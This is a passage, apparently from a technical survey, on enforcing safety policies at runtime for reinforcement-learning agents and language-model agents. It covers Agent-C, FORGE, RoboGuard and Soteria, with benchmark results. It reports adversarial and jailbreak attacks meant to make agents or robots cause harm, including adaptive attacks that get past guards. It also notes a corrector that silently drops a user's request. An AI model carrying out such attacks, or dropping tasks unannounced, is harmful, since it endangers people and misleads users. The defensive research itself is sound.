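The paper's main result is that replacement earned the most reward of the three methods during training, averaged over all five algorithms. But the best method varied by algorithm. In the table, masking did best with TD3, and projection did best with the continuous version of PPO. In the last row, the agent without an enforcer earned the most reward and committed no violations in the final trials, so protection somewhat reduced performance in that case. In the first two rows, the unprotected agents violated the safety rule almost constantly and performed far worse than the protected ones.

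Replacement also intervened less often than projection. With a fourth algorithm, SAC, the enforcer changed 5% of actions under random replacement and 52% under projection. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because projection puts the system at the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain for the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none. The robot at (3, 1), for example, touches the wall, so half of all directions lead through it. Small rounding errors at the edge can also leave the minimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues propose projecting to a point some distance inside the safe set instead.

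Penalising interventions generally helped. With a penalty, both replacement and projection earned more reward on average than the agents without an enforcer. Crediting the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, probably because replacement actions differ more from what the agent would have chosen.

The comparison was less fair to masking. No method existed for masking continuous actions, so Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple one that maps the agent's whole range of actions into a box inside the safe set. This discards many safe actions if the safe set isn't shaped like a box. The researchers describe masking as easy to implement and effective for discrete actions, and they recommend projection mainly to those who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

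These early results come from two small tasks and four implementations: replacement with a random safe action, replacement with a fail-safe controller, and one version each of projection and masking. Krasowski and colleagues asked for tests on more complex problems before anyone generalised the ranking. The guarantee held in every protected run, and that finding is more reliable than the ranking because it follows from a proof whose assumptions the simulation satisfied.

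### What the guarantee assumes

The proof is by induction. A state is provably safe if φ accepts at least one action in it. By definition, φ accepts an action only if every state the action could lead to is safe and also has an accepted action. So if the system starts in a provably safe state and the enforcer executes only accepted actions, the enforcer always has another accepted action to take until the run ends.

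A shield can guarantee safety only if a safe action is available at every step, which isn't true in some environments. A self-driving car cannot avoid every collision, because another driver may hit it while it is parked. Engineers therefore often weaken the specification to legal safety, under which a collision that other road users make inevitable doesn't count as the car's violation. The guarantee then covers a weaker policy than most passengers would have in mind.

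The proof also needs a model that includes everything the environment might do. The model can be much simpler than reality if it errs on the side of caution, for instance by allowing for stronger wind than the drone will meet. If the environment does something the model leaves out, the guarantee no longer applies. In the example with the single traffic light, the shield lets the light turn green when the sensor reads `clear`, because in the model a vehicle cannot arrive without a warning. If the sensor misses a vehicle, the light may have to break a rule in the next step, and the shield cannot prevent it. Krasowski and colleagues add that the system must observe its own state to within known error bounds, so a car's guarantee depends on its cameras as well as its shield.

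A more cautious model makes such failures rarer but leaves the agent fewer actions. In the extreme case, a car that may never take a risk stays parked. Computational limits also reduce the agent's options, because exact calculations of the safe set quickly become impractical. One standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, is infeasible for systems with more than about four state variables. Faster methods find a smaller set within the safe set, so they reject some safe actions.

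For the assistant's login and cap policies, both assumptions are easy to satisfy. Doing nothing always complies, and the policies concern only the assistant's own actions, so the enforcer needs no model of anyone else. The assumptions are harder to satisfy for a policy about the user's bank balance. Suppose the balance is 100, it must never fall below zero, and one direct debit of up to 50 is still due on an unknown date. A payment of 60 breaks no rule today, but it leaves only 40, so a debit of 50 would overdraw the account, and the enforcer cannot block the debit. A shield would therefore limit the payment to 50. If the debit turns out to be 80, that payment still leads to an overdraft, even though the shield acted correctly under its model.

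## Replacing a forbidden tool call in a language-model agent

Tool calls usually have no measurable distance between them, so an enforcer cannot replace a forbidden call with the nearest permitted one, as it can with a robot's movements. Instead, a person can write the replacement in advance, the agent's own model can generate further calls until one passes a check, or a second model can learn to correct forbidden calls.

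### Responses written in advance

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which whoever writes a rule chooses its trigger, condition and response. The trigger is an event, such as a planned action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of its task. The condition is a set of yes-or-no tests, which programmers write as ordinary functions. The response follows if every test returns true.

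In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and its response is to ask the user. The payment goes through immediately if Bob is the user's son, but waits for approval if he is a new colleague.

AgentSpec offers four responses:

- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` lets the user approve the action or abort.
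- `invoke_action` executes an action that the rule's author has specified.
- `llm_self_examine` reports the violation to the model, which then plans a different action.

Only `invoke_action` lets the enforcer supply the replacement. For the login policy, a rule could trigger on `read`, test whether a login is missing and invoke `auth`. Under the paper's formal definition, the invoked action replaces the planned one, so the agent would have to propose `read` again. The edit automaton for the same policy inserts `auth` and then passes the waiting `read` without the agent having to propose it again.

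This works well when somebody can name a good replacement before the agent runs. For example, one of the driving rules sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. A forbidden refund is harder to replace, because the right account depends on the order. Whoever writes the rule would need code that looks up the original payment method, and even then the customer might prefer to keep the goods.

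Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. They gave the coding agent 25 kinds of risky request, with 30 cases of each, and report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. The counts in their table add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The higher figure probably excludes 58 programs in two categories where the agent had not written the requested bug. Without those programs, the share is 91%. The researchers then acted as the user and let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless.

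With AgentSpec, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, compared with as many as 79% in one category, breaking and dropping things, without it. Its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. These results provide more evidence about blocking than about replacement, since the published coding rule requires inspection, the published household rule stops the run, and only the driving rules changed the agent's action and let it continue.

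### An edit automaton for the Model Context Protocol

AgentSpec's rules attach to the software that runs the agent. An enforcer could also sit between the agent and its tools. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardizes this connection. Agents use it to discover and call tools on outside servers, and every call is a message in the same format.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose an edit automaton that reads these messages. Like the original edit automaton, it moves between states, but it has a finite number of them, and a single function determines whether to allow each action, suppress it or change it into a different one.

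This definition replaces an action in one step, where the original edit automaton needed an insertion and a drop. But it turns each proposed action into at most one executed action, which is too few for one of the paper's own examples. Acharya and Gupta want the automaton to insert a request for the user's confirmation before a risky operation, but the definition has no output that inserts an action and then reconsiders the original one. The automaton could modify a payment into a confirmation request, but the payment would then be lost unless the agent proposed it again. The automaton also has finitely many states, so it cannot keep a separate running total for each of an unlimited number of recipients, as the cap policy requires.

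Another of the proposed policies would remove suspected malicious instructions from a call's arguments before the call reaches the server. The automaton can define exactly what happens after it classifies text as malicious, but the classification is guesswork. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that they have neither implemented nor tested the design. Their estimate that it would cover 91% of the threats they list comes from matching its parts to those threats.

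### Blocking with an explanation

Instead of using replacements written in advance, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems (PCAS) blocks the forbidden call, explains why, and lets the agent propose what to do next. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across frontier models, with no violations in the runs under enforcement. Both results can be true only if the compliance score also counts something besides executed violations, such as whether the agent finished the task.

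Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe what appears to be a later version of the system, called FORGE. Its policies use Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. One rule reads:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The enforcer blocks action `a` if it sends something outside the organisation, has been influenced by untrusted material, and may contain secrets. Further rules mark an event as tainted, meaning influenced by untrusted material, if it depends on another tainted event. The taint therefore passes from a malicious web page to the model's next message and then to the email that follows. To apply these rules, FORGE keeps a graph of which messages and tool results each event may depend on. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes precedence.

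Palumbo and colleagues show how an agent can get from a blocked call to an allowed one. In their test, five agents worked together to assess the side effects of drugs, and an agent had to register with a supervisor before it queried the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, the enforcer blocked 40 queries, after which the agent read the denial message, registered and tried again, without anyone having written a rule that turned a query into a registration. All 15 trials still gave the correct answer, though the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

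FORGE does edit some calls. When a web request needs a credential, the enforcer can add it on the server side, so the agent never handles it. This is the reverse of the password problem with `auth`.

On τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

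### Turning the policy into a formula

After a check blocks a tool call, the agent may propose another forbidden one, and each failed attempt uses up a step of the run. Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, instead checks the call as the model writes it. The model then produces alternatives before the rest of the system sees any of them.

Agent-C's policy language has predicates such as `Before`, `After`, `Forall` and `Exists`, and Agent-C translates each into first-order logic. For the assistant's login policy, the formula Ψ is:

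∀t: (call t is `read`) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: (call t′ is a successful `auth`).

Let τ be the trace so far and a the proposed call. Agent-C writes τ followed by a as a list of facts about what happens at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then checks whether these facts and Ψ can be true together. It can reason about numbers and strings as well as plain logic.

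Suppose the trace is empty and the model proposes `read`. The call would be at position 0, so Ψ requires a successful `auth` at some position before 0. There isn't one, so the formula has no solution and Agent-C rejects the call. If the trace already has a successful `auth` at position 0, `read` would be at position 1. Then t′ = 0 satisfies the condition, so Agent-C allows the call.

The solver may fill the positions after the proposed call in any way that satisfies the policy, so the call passes if at least one continuation complies. Requiring every continuation to comply would be far too strict, since an agent could nearly always do something forbidden later.

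Under the confirmation policy, this test accepts `pay`, and Agent-C detects a missing `confirm` only when the model tries to finish. Agent-C then adds an end marker to the trace, the formula has no solution, and the run ends with an error status. The theorem about complete runs covers only those that end normally, so Agent-C has the same limit as Ray's gates.

The test is also less strict than a shield's, because Agent-C's solver needs to find only one set of future facts that satisfies the formula, instead of accounting for all possible ones. Suppose every payment needs a confirmation afterwards, and the policy allows confirmations only while an office is open. Agent-C would accept a payment a minute before closing time, because the formula has a solution in which the office stays open.

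### Generating calls until one passes

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, Agent-C controls the generation piece by piece:

1. The model generates the name of a function. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C checks whether the run may end there.
2. The model generates the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number, Agent-C erases that argument and the model writes it again.
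3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the facts that the policy needs, such as who owns an order, and runs the solver.
4. If the formula has a solution, the call goes to the tool runner. Otherwise Agent-C erases everything back to the function name, and the model tries again with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.

If the model's first choice is a premature `read`, its next might be `auth`. The replacement comes from the model's own probability distribution, so it tends to be a call the model might have proposed anyway. If every retry were an independent sample, the result would be the same as masking, with each permitted call keeping its probability relative to the others. The penalties change these proportions, but without them the open-weight models would presumably write the same forbidden call every time. Kamath and colleagues ran those models at temperature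 zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's output), so Agent-C cannot rewind a closed model to the middle of a call. Instead, it waits for the complete call and checks it. If the call is forbidden, Agent-C discards it and submits the whole prompt again. The check still catches every forbidden call, but retries cost more.

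Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On retail tasks, resubmitting the prompt raised the average output per model call from 359 to 600 tokens and lowered the share of tasks completed within the rules from 42.1% to 36.5%. On airline tasks, output rose from 415 to 899 tokens and the share fell from 39.3% to 36.7%.

Agent-C may run out of retries before it finds a permitted call. It then substitutes a call to a dummy tool, `emit_error`, which only adds a message with the possible reasons for the failure to the model's next prompt. In this worst case, Agent-C blocks the action and explains why, much like PCAS.

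### What Agent-C guarantees

Under the soundness theorem, if the trace satisfies the specification and Agent-C outputs a call, the trace still satisfies it after that call is added. Here, "satisfies" has the weaker meaning that some compliant continuation exists. The proof covers every point where the algorithm can return something. The algorithm returns a real tool call only after the solver has found a solution, and `emit_error` cannot break any rule because it appears in no specification. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model is weak or following an attacker's instructions.

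The theorem assumes that the functions that look up facts return correct answers and that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. Most importantly, it applies to the formula, which may not match the rule it came from. For example, the shop's refund rule requires that a gift card already exist, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text `gift_card`. A refund to an invented card would pass the solver, and only the refund tool could then stop it.

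### The tests on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the simulated customer tries to get the agent to break a rule. They report conformance, which is the share of runs that comply with the policy, and utility, which they define as the share of tasks completed correctly without any violation.

The table shows the results for the two closed models on the ordinary tasks.

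| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Across ordinary and adversarial tasks combined, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The paper's summary reports that overall safe success rates rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These rates do not match the table of results by domain. Weighted by the number of tasks, the table gives a rise from roughly 66% to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61% to 64% for GPT-5, so the summary must use a different weighting or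 a different set of tasks. The gain is three to five percentage points either way.

The theorem predicts perfect conformance, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the software works. The safe success rate is more informative because it can't be derived from a theorem. On airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from breaking the policy in 30% of runs to never breaking it, but its safe success rate rose by only 1.5 points. Most of the runs that Agent-C kept within the rules still failed at the task.

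The effect is largest on the adversarial tasks. Without an enforcer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the policy in 4 of the 17 retail tasks and carried out the harmful goal in 5. With Agent-C, it complied in all 17 and never carried out the harmful goal.

For the open-weight models, Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a judge that reads the policy in plain English and decides whether each call violates it. The results for Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks were:

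| Enforcer | Retail conformance | Retail safe success | Airline conformance | Airline safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C did clearly better on retail tasks, but AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks within the rules, although it let some violations through on others. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and configured them only to reject calls, so the comparison didn't test `invoke_action` or `llm_self_examine`. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 with no enforcer.

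Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and newer models may need less correction. FORGE's τ²-Bench results, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, offer some evidence on this. Enforcement raised Opus's success on airline tasks from 78.5% to 86.0%, but on retail tasks only from 88.4% to 89.0%. This is not a replication of Agent-C, because FORGE blocks calls instead of regenerating them and the benchmark is different.

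### Models trained to correct the agent

AgentSpec and Agent-C need a rule that software can check. Many things an operator wants to prevent, such as an agent following an instruction hidden in a document, are hard to express as such a rule. Some researchers have therefore trained models to recognise and correct bad decisions directly.

Many agents write a short passage of reasoning, often called a thought, before each action. *AgentBoundary* (2026) describes a trained model, the aligner, that rewrites this thought. The agent then generates its next action from the rewritten thought. If the agent's thought were "the customer gave an order number, so I'll look it up", the aligner might change it to "I need to verify the customer's identity first", and the agent would probably propose `auth`. The aligner doesn't edit the tool call itself, so it doesn't need to know the exact format of every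 tool.

The paper evaluates the aligner on ten combinations of a model and the software around it. The two most important measures are progress on legitimate tasks that are easy to mistake for harmful ones and safety on harmful tasks that look innocent. Progress improved in all ten combinations, which matters because a corrector could easily gain safety by refusing more. The aligner improved or maintained safety in eight combinations but reduced it in the other two. A sound enforcer could not increase violations of the policy it enforces.

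*MirrorGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer. Its fine-tuned corrector receives the agent's thought along with the user's instruction, the history and the current observation. The corrector's instructions are to repeat a safe thought word for word, to correct an unsafe or illogical one so that it still serves the user's goal, and to refuse if the user's request is itself unsafe. The first instruction is a transparency requirement in plain English, and the second covers forbidden proposals, which the formal definition of transparency leaves open.

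Training and instructions only make the desired behaviour more likely. The corrector may miss a dangerous thought or alter a harmless one, and the agent may generate a forbidden call even from a good thought. No step in the process rules out a forbidden call, so there is no soundness theorem like Agent-C's. Checking the new call against a specification would restore soundness, but only for the policies that someone has specified.

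A corrected action can also fail to advance the user's task. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses a prompted model, rather than one trained for the purpose, to revise risky actions. In the prompt's example, an agent is about to heat an electronic device in a microwave, and the revision has it put the device on a table instead. This is safe but does not heat the device, and a user who saw only that the plan had finished might not realise that the agent had dropped the request.

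Other systems train a model to judge the call and leave the rewriting to the agent. *ToolSafe* (2026) trains its guard model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for recognising harmful requests, attacks hidden in tool results and unsafe calls. The guard examines each call before execution and passes its analysis to the agent. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), when the guard flags a call, the agent must either refuse or propose a safer call, which the guard also examines. This second check reduces the risk, but because the same model makes both checks, it may misjudge both calls.

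A flagged agent might also find another way to do the same harm. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested for this and found that no agent switched to another unsafe call in 31 attempts to revise a plan after feedback. If the attempts were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. In the same paper, checking calls before execution reduced the share of unsafe calls from 10.6% to 2.2%.

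## Repairing a whole plan before the first action

The systems for language-model agents described so far work on one step at a time. Dantas and colleagues, who searched the literature in May 2026, found that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. They rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. If an agent writes out a whole plan before acting, an enforcer can change an early step to make a later one possible.

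### What a whole plan reveals

A plan shows whether a required later step is missing, such as the `confirm` after a `pay`. The enforcer can then add the step or send the plan back before the agent pays, which a gate that checks only the payment can't do.

A plan can also reveal a dead end, where every step so far was allowed but no allowed step completes the task. Suppose an airline accepts at most three gift cards per booking, and a customer wants to exchange her flight for one that she would pay for with four. The agent cancels the old booking, which the policy allows, and then proposes the new one, which the policy forbids. An enforcer that checks one call at a time correctly blocks the second call, but the customer now has no flight. An enforcer that has the whole plan can reject it before the cancellation. (A shield also looks ahead, but only to keep the policy satisfiable, not to complete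 the user's task.)

### Repairing a plan instead of replacing it

Planning researchers dealt with failed plans long before language models. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) traces this work back to STRIPS, a 1972 robot problem solver with a monitoring system that detected failures during execution and replanned. Some later researchers computed a new plan from scratch after each failure. Others tried to keep as much of the old plan as possible, which is called plan repair. Kambhampati described a version of this in 1990 as minimal perturbation planning. In 2006, Fox and colleagues introduced plan stability, a measure of how much the new plan differs from the old one.

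*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), a study of agents that revise travel itineraries, states the aim of repair as a formula. Let P be the original plan, F the set of feasible plans, and d(P, X) the number of changes between P and another plan X. The ideal repair is

P* ∈ arg min d(P, X), where X ranges over F.

The count covers commitments, such as the flight on a route or the hotel in a city, and ignores differences in wording. Feasibility takes priority over keeping commitments, since a hotel booking is no use if the traveller can't get there. For an enforcer, a feasible plan must also comply with the policy. The formula then describes the same projection that a safety filter applies to a robot's movement, but for a whole plan instead of a single action.

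Repair preserves much more of the original plan than replanning does. According to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), Fox and colleagues found that repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions on one set of test problems, while replanning changed 66.0%. In a study of itineraries by Yuan and colleagues, repair preserved 86–92% of the content and replanning 57–65%. Repairing the itinerary level by level also completed at least as many tasks as replanning, except when several disruptions coincided and the strongest model did the replanning. These experiments tested repair on plans that a change in the world had spoiled, so they are only indirect evidence about plans that break a policy.

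The repair with the lowest total penalty depends on the penalty for each type of change. Take the plan `read`, `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)`. It breaks the login policy because `read` comes before `auth`, and the confirmation policy because no `confirm` follows the payment. No single change fixes both, but several pairs of changes do. In the table, the equal penalties are 1 for adding an action, deleting one or swapping two neighbours. The unequal penalties are 1 for a swap, 2 for an addition and 5 for a deletion. Deletion has the highest penalty because it removes something the agent planned to do.

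| Repaired plan | Changes | Cost at equal prices | Cost at unequal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| `auth` | Delete `read` and `pay` | 2 | 10 |
| `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)`, `confirm` | Delete `read`, add `confirm` | 2 | 7 |
| `auth`, `read`, `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)`, `confirm` | Add `auth` and `confirm` | 2 | 4 |
| `auth`, `read`, `pay(Ana, 60)`, `confirm` | Swap `read` and `auth`, add `confirm` | 2 | 3 |

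With equal edit penalties, all four repairs tie, although the first one discards most of the plan. With the unequal penalties, the last repair has the lowest total because it keeps all three proposed actions and adds only the missing one. If only the user may confirm payments, the operator can rule out adding `confirm`. The repair with the lowest penalty is then `auth`, `read`, with a total of 6, and no payment goes out.

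### When the rules and the goal conflict

Sometimes no plan satisfies every rule and also reaches the goal. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a self-driving car behind a parked car. The car should avoid collisions, reach its destination and stay in the right lane, but it can only get past by leaving the lane. Minimum-violation planning looks for the plan that breaks the least important rules.

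The method starts from a model of the robot's possible moves and a list of rules φ₁, …, φₙ in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each rule has a reward, and the planner looks for the trace τ that maximises

Rew(τ) = the sum of rew(φᵢ) over all rules φᵢ that τ satisfies.

If the rewards are powers of two, each rule outweighs all less important rules combined. For the car, avoiding collisions could earn 4, reaching the destination 2 and staying in lane 1. Overtaking then earns 6, while waiting behind the parked car earns 5 and driving into it to clear the way earns at most 3. The car therefore overtakes.

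Tůmová and colleagues combine all the rules into one automaton with the rewards as weights, join it to the model of the robot's moves, and search the result once for the best path. This avoids trying every subset of the rules, as a naive planner would, which could mean up to 2ⁿ subsets for n rules. They prove that the search finds an optimal trace, but the automaton can still grow exponentially with the length of the rules.

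In this scheme, a car that leaves its lane for a moment loses the same reward as one that stays on the wrong side for the whole trip. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, instead measure a violation by the parts of the trace that would have to be erased for the rest to obey the rule. Each erased part adds a penalty equal to its duration multiplied by the rule's priority, and they choose the set of parts with the lowest total penalty. Five seconds in the wrong lane, at priority 1, therefore adds a penalty of 5. Among the routes that reach the goal, their planner picks those with the lowest penalty and then takes the fastest of these.

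This method guarantees the goal even if that means breaking safety rules, which is the reverse of what an enforcer should do. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defends the approach on the grounds that a system generally can't satisfy all its rules under all conditions. To use the method for enforcement, the operator has to give the policy more weight than everything else and treat the agent's plan as a set of preferences.

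The result then depends on how finely the operator divides the plan when assigning rewards. Suppose a robot plans to visit rooms A, B and C, and the policy forbids B. If complying with the policy earns 2 and carrying out the whole plan earns 1, visiting only A and C earns 2, the same as staying put. If compliance earns 4 and each visit earns 1, visiting A and C earns 6, while staying put earns 4. The planner favors keeping the permitted part of the plan only if that part has its own reward.

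### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, apply this line of work to robots that take their plans from a language model. Their enforcer, RoboGuard, works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts, its designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm others", and describes the robot's commands, such as `goto`.
2. While the robot is running, a second language model reads these rules together with the robot's current map, which lists regions, objects and the connections between them. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in this place and writes the result as constraints in LTL. If region 1 is hazardous, for example, it writes `G(!goto(region_1))`, which means that the robot must never go there.
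3. A program builds an automaton from the constraints and runs the robot's proposed plan through it, one action after another.
4. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan complies and RoboGuard returns it unchanged.

The model that writes the constraints doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious user can't give it instructions directly. Some of its constraints apply to later steps in the plan. For rules against blocking a place, for example, its instructions suggest requiring a robot that goes there to go somewhere else later. Like the confirmation policy, this constraint requires a later step, and the automaton can check for that step because it has the whole plan.

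Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard produces a plan that "maximally follows" the proposed one while satisfying the safety constraints. But if the plan fails the check, the published algorithm returns only the safety specification and doesn't look for a compliant plan close to the original. For the robot with three rooms, it would return the formula "never go to B", which leaves out the visits to A and C. The algorithm has no step that turns this formula into a new sequence of actions.

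The difference comes from how RoboGuard simplifies the method of Tůmová and colleagues. RoboGuard compares only two specifications, the safety constraints and the whole proposed plan, so a plan with one forbidden step counts the same as a plan with ten. It is transparent, but as published it checks plans and doesn't repair them.

Its theorem states that the result satisfies the safety constraints whatever plan the robot's model proposes. The theorem doesn't cover whether the constraints are the right ones, so Ravichandran and colleagues tested whether they are. They wrote ten phrasings of each of seven harmful tasks and ran all seventy in three simulated environments. OpenAI's GPT-4o both planned the robot's actions and wrote the constraints. The table shows how often the harmful tasks succeeded.

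| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack that adapts to RoboGuard's decisions | not applicable | 2.5% |
| Attack that also sees the guard's internal state and the map | not applicable | 5.2% |

The failures occurred when the second model left out a constraint or got one wrong. In some tests, it had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. In one set of environments, removing step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also making the model's output more random raised it to 25.7%, though the added randomness made no difference while the model still reasoned step by step.

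The robot completed all its safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, but few sensible constraints would affect tasks such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs. The results don't show whether RoboGuard would permit a legitimate task that takes the robot close to a person. The planner used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer one might refuse more of the harmful requests itself or produce plans that are harder to assess.

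Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot with 35 harmful requests. The strongest attack always succeeded without the enforcer and never with it. In one test, the user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot's sensors added a person to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and stopped the robot from driving towards them. The enforcer has to keep checking plans as the map changes, because a plan that complies under the old map may break the rules under the new one.

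### Soteria: proving a plan correct

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name for tool-using agents such as customer-service assistants. The system returns a failed plan to the agent's planner with an explanation, so that the planner can repair it. A language model first drafts formal specifications from the company's written policy, and people check and complete them. This took a few hours for each of the paper's three benchmarks.

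A list of actions is too rigid for such an agent because the right action often depends on an earlier result. Soteria therefore represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a kind of flowchart in which transitions connect states. Each transition performs at most one action, and the agent may take it only if a condition called a guard is true.

In the paper's main example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking (other grounds exist, but the example leaves them out), and the agent must first check that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights. The planner proposes this plan:

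| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | Fetch the reservation | `CHECK_AGE` |
| `CHECK_AGE` | Calculate `hrs`, the hours since booking | `CHECK_RULES` |
| `CHECK_RULES` | None | `DO_CANCEL` if `hrs` ≤ 24, otherwise `NOT_PERMITTED` |
| `DO_CANCEL` | Cancel the reservation | `DONE` |

The plan looks reasonable but never checks whether the customer has flown. In one test without an enforcer, GPT-5.4-mini made the same mistake when it cancelled two reservations, and the benchmark gave it full credit because the reservations ended up cancelled as expected.

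Soteria translates the plan into claims that must hold on every path through it, known as proof obligations, and passes them to Dafny, a program that tries to prove such claims automatically. They cover three requirements:

- Every tool call must satisfy the tool's precondition, for example that the amount of a payment is positive. If Σ(s) stands for everything known about the plan's variables in state s, g for the guard and P for the precondition, Dafny has to prove that Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
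- The plan must never get stuck. In `CHECK_RULES`, one guard covers `hrs` ≤ 24 and the other `hrs` > 24, so one of them always holds. If the first guard were `hrs` < 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent with no permitted transition, and the check would fail.
- Every complete path must satisfy every policy.

For the policy check, Soteria adds a log of the relevant calls to the version of the plan that Dafny examines. Each entry records the step, the arguments and the result. At the end of every path, Dafny must prove that each cancellation in the log comes after a flown-flight check on the same reservation that returned "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. On the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no such check, so the proof fails and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool.

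The planner then receives the name of the failed rule and tries again. The repair adds a state `CHECK_FLOWN` between `LOOKUP` and `CHECK_AGE`. The plan also needs a guard that allows the cancellation only if this check returns "true". Dafny can confirm that the repaired plan complies, but the process doesn't search for the smallest change, so the planner may rewrite more of the plan than necessary.

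The planner can retry up to eight times. To keep plans short, it can use ready-made sub-plans, which Soteria verifies separately, for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, Dafny fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

### From the verified plan to the executed actions

Dafny's proof covers every path through a fully verified plan. It assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate and that any value the plan gets from a language model meets its stated conditions. The plan can't contain loops. The proof doesn't cover an agent that departs from its plan, which a language model may do at any step. Some plans are also still only partly verified after the last retry.

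Soteria therefore adds a runtime monitor, which compares each proposed call with the specifications and the trace so far. If the agent tries to cancel before the flown-flight check, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step. The agent also sees the plan's remaining steps, so it can tell how to continue. It may still make calls that aren't in the plan, such as looking up a second reservation, as long as they break no rule. In a stricter mode, Soteria runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan doesn't allow at that point.

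The monitor can enforce rules about what must come first without a verified plan. Like Agent-C, however, it cannot guarantee that required later steps happen. For example, one specification requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, but the monitor checks for a missing read only when the task ends. The proof guarantees the later read only if the agent follows a fully verified plan to the end.

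### What Soteria achieved in tests

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long, multi-tool tasks such as editing files and documents. They compared it with an agent that had no enforcer and with three other enforcers: AgentSpec, a language-model judge called NeMo Guardrails, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions at runtime.

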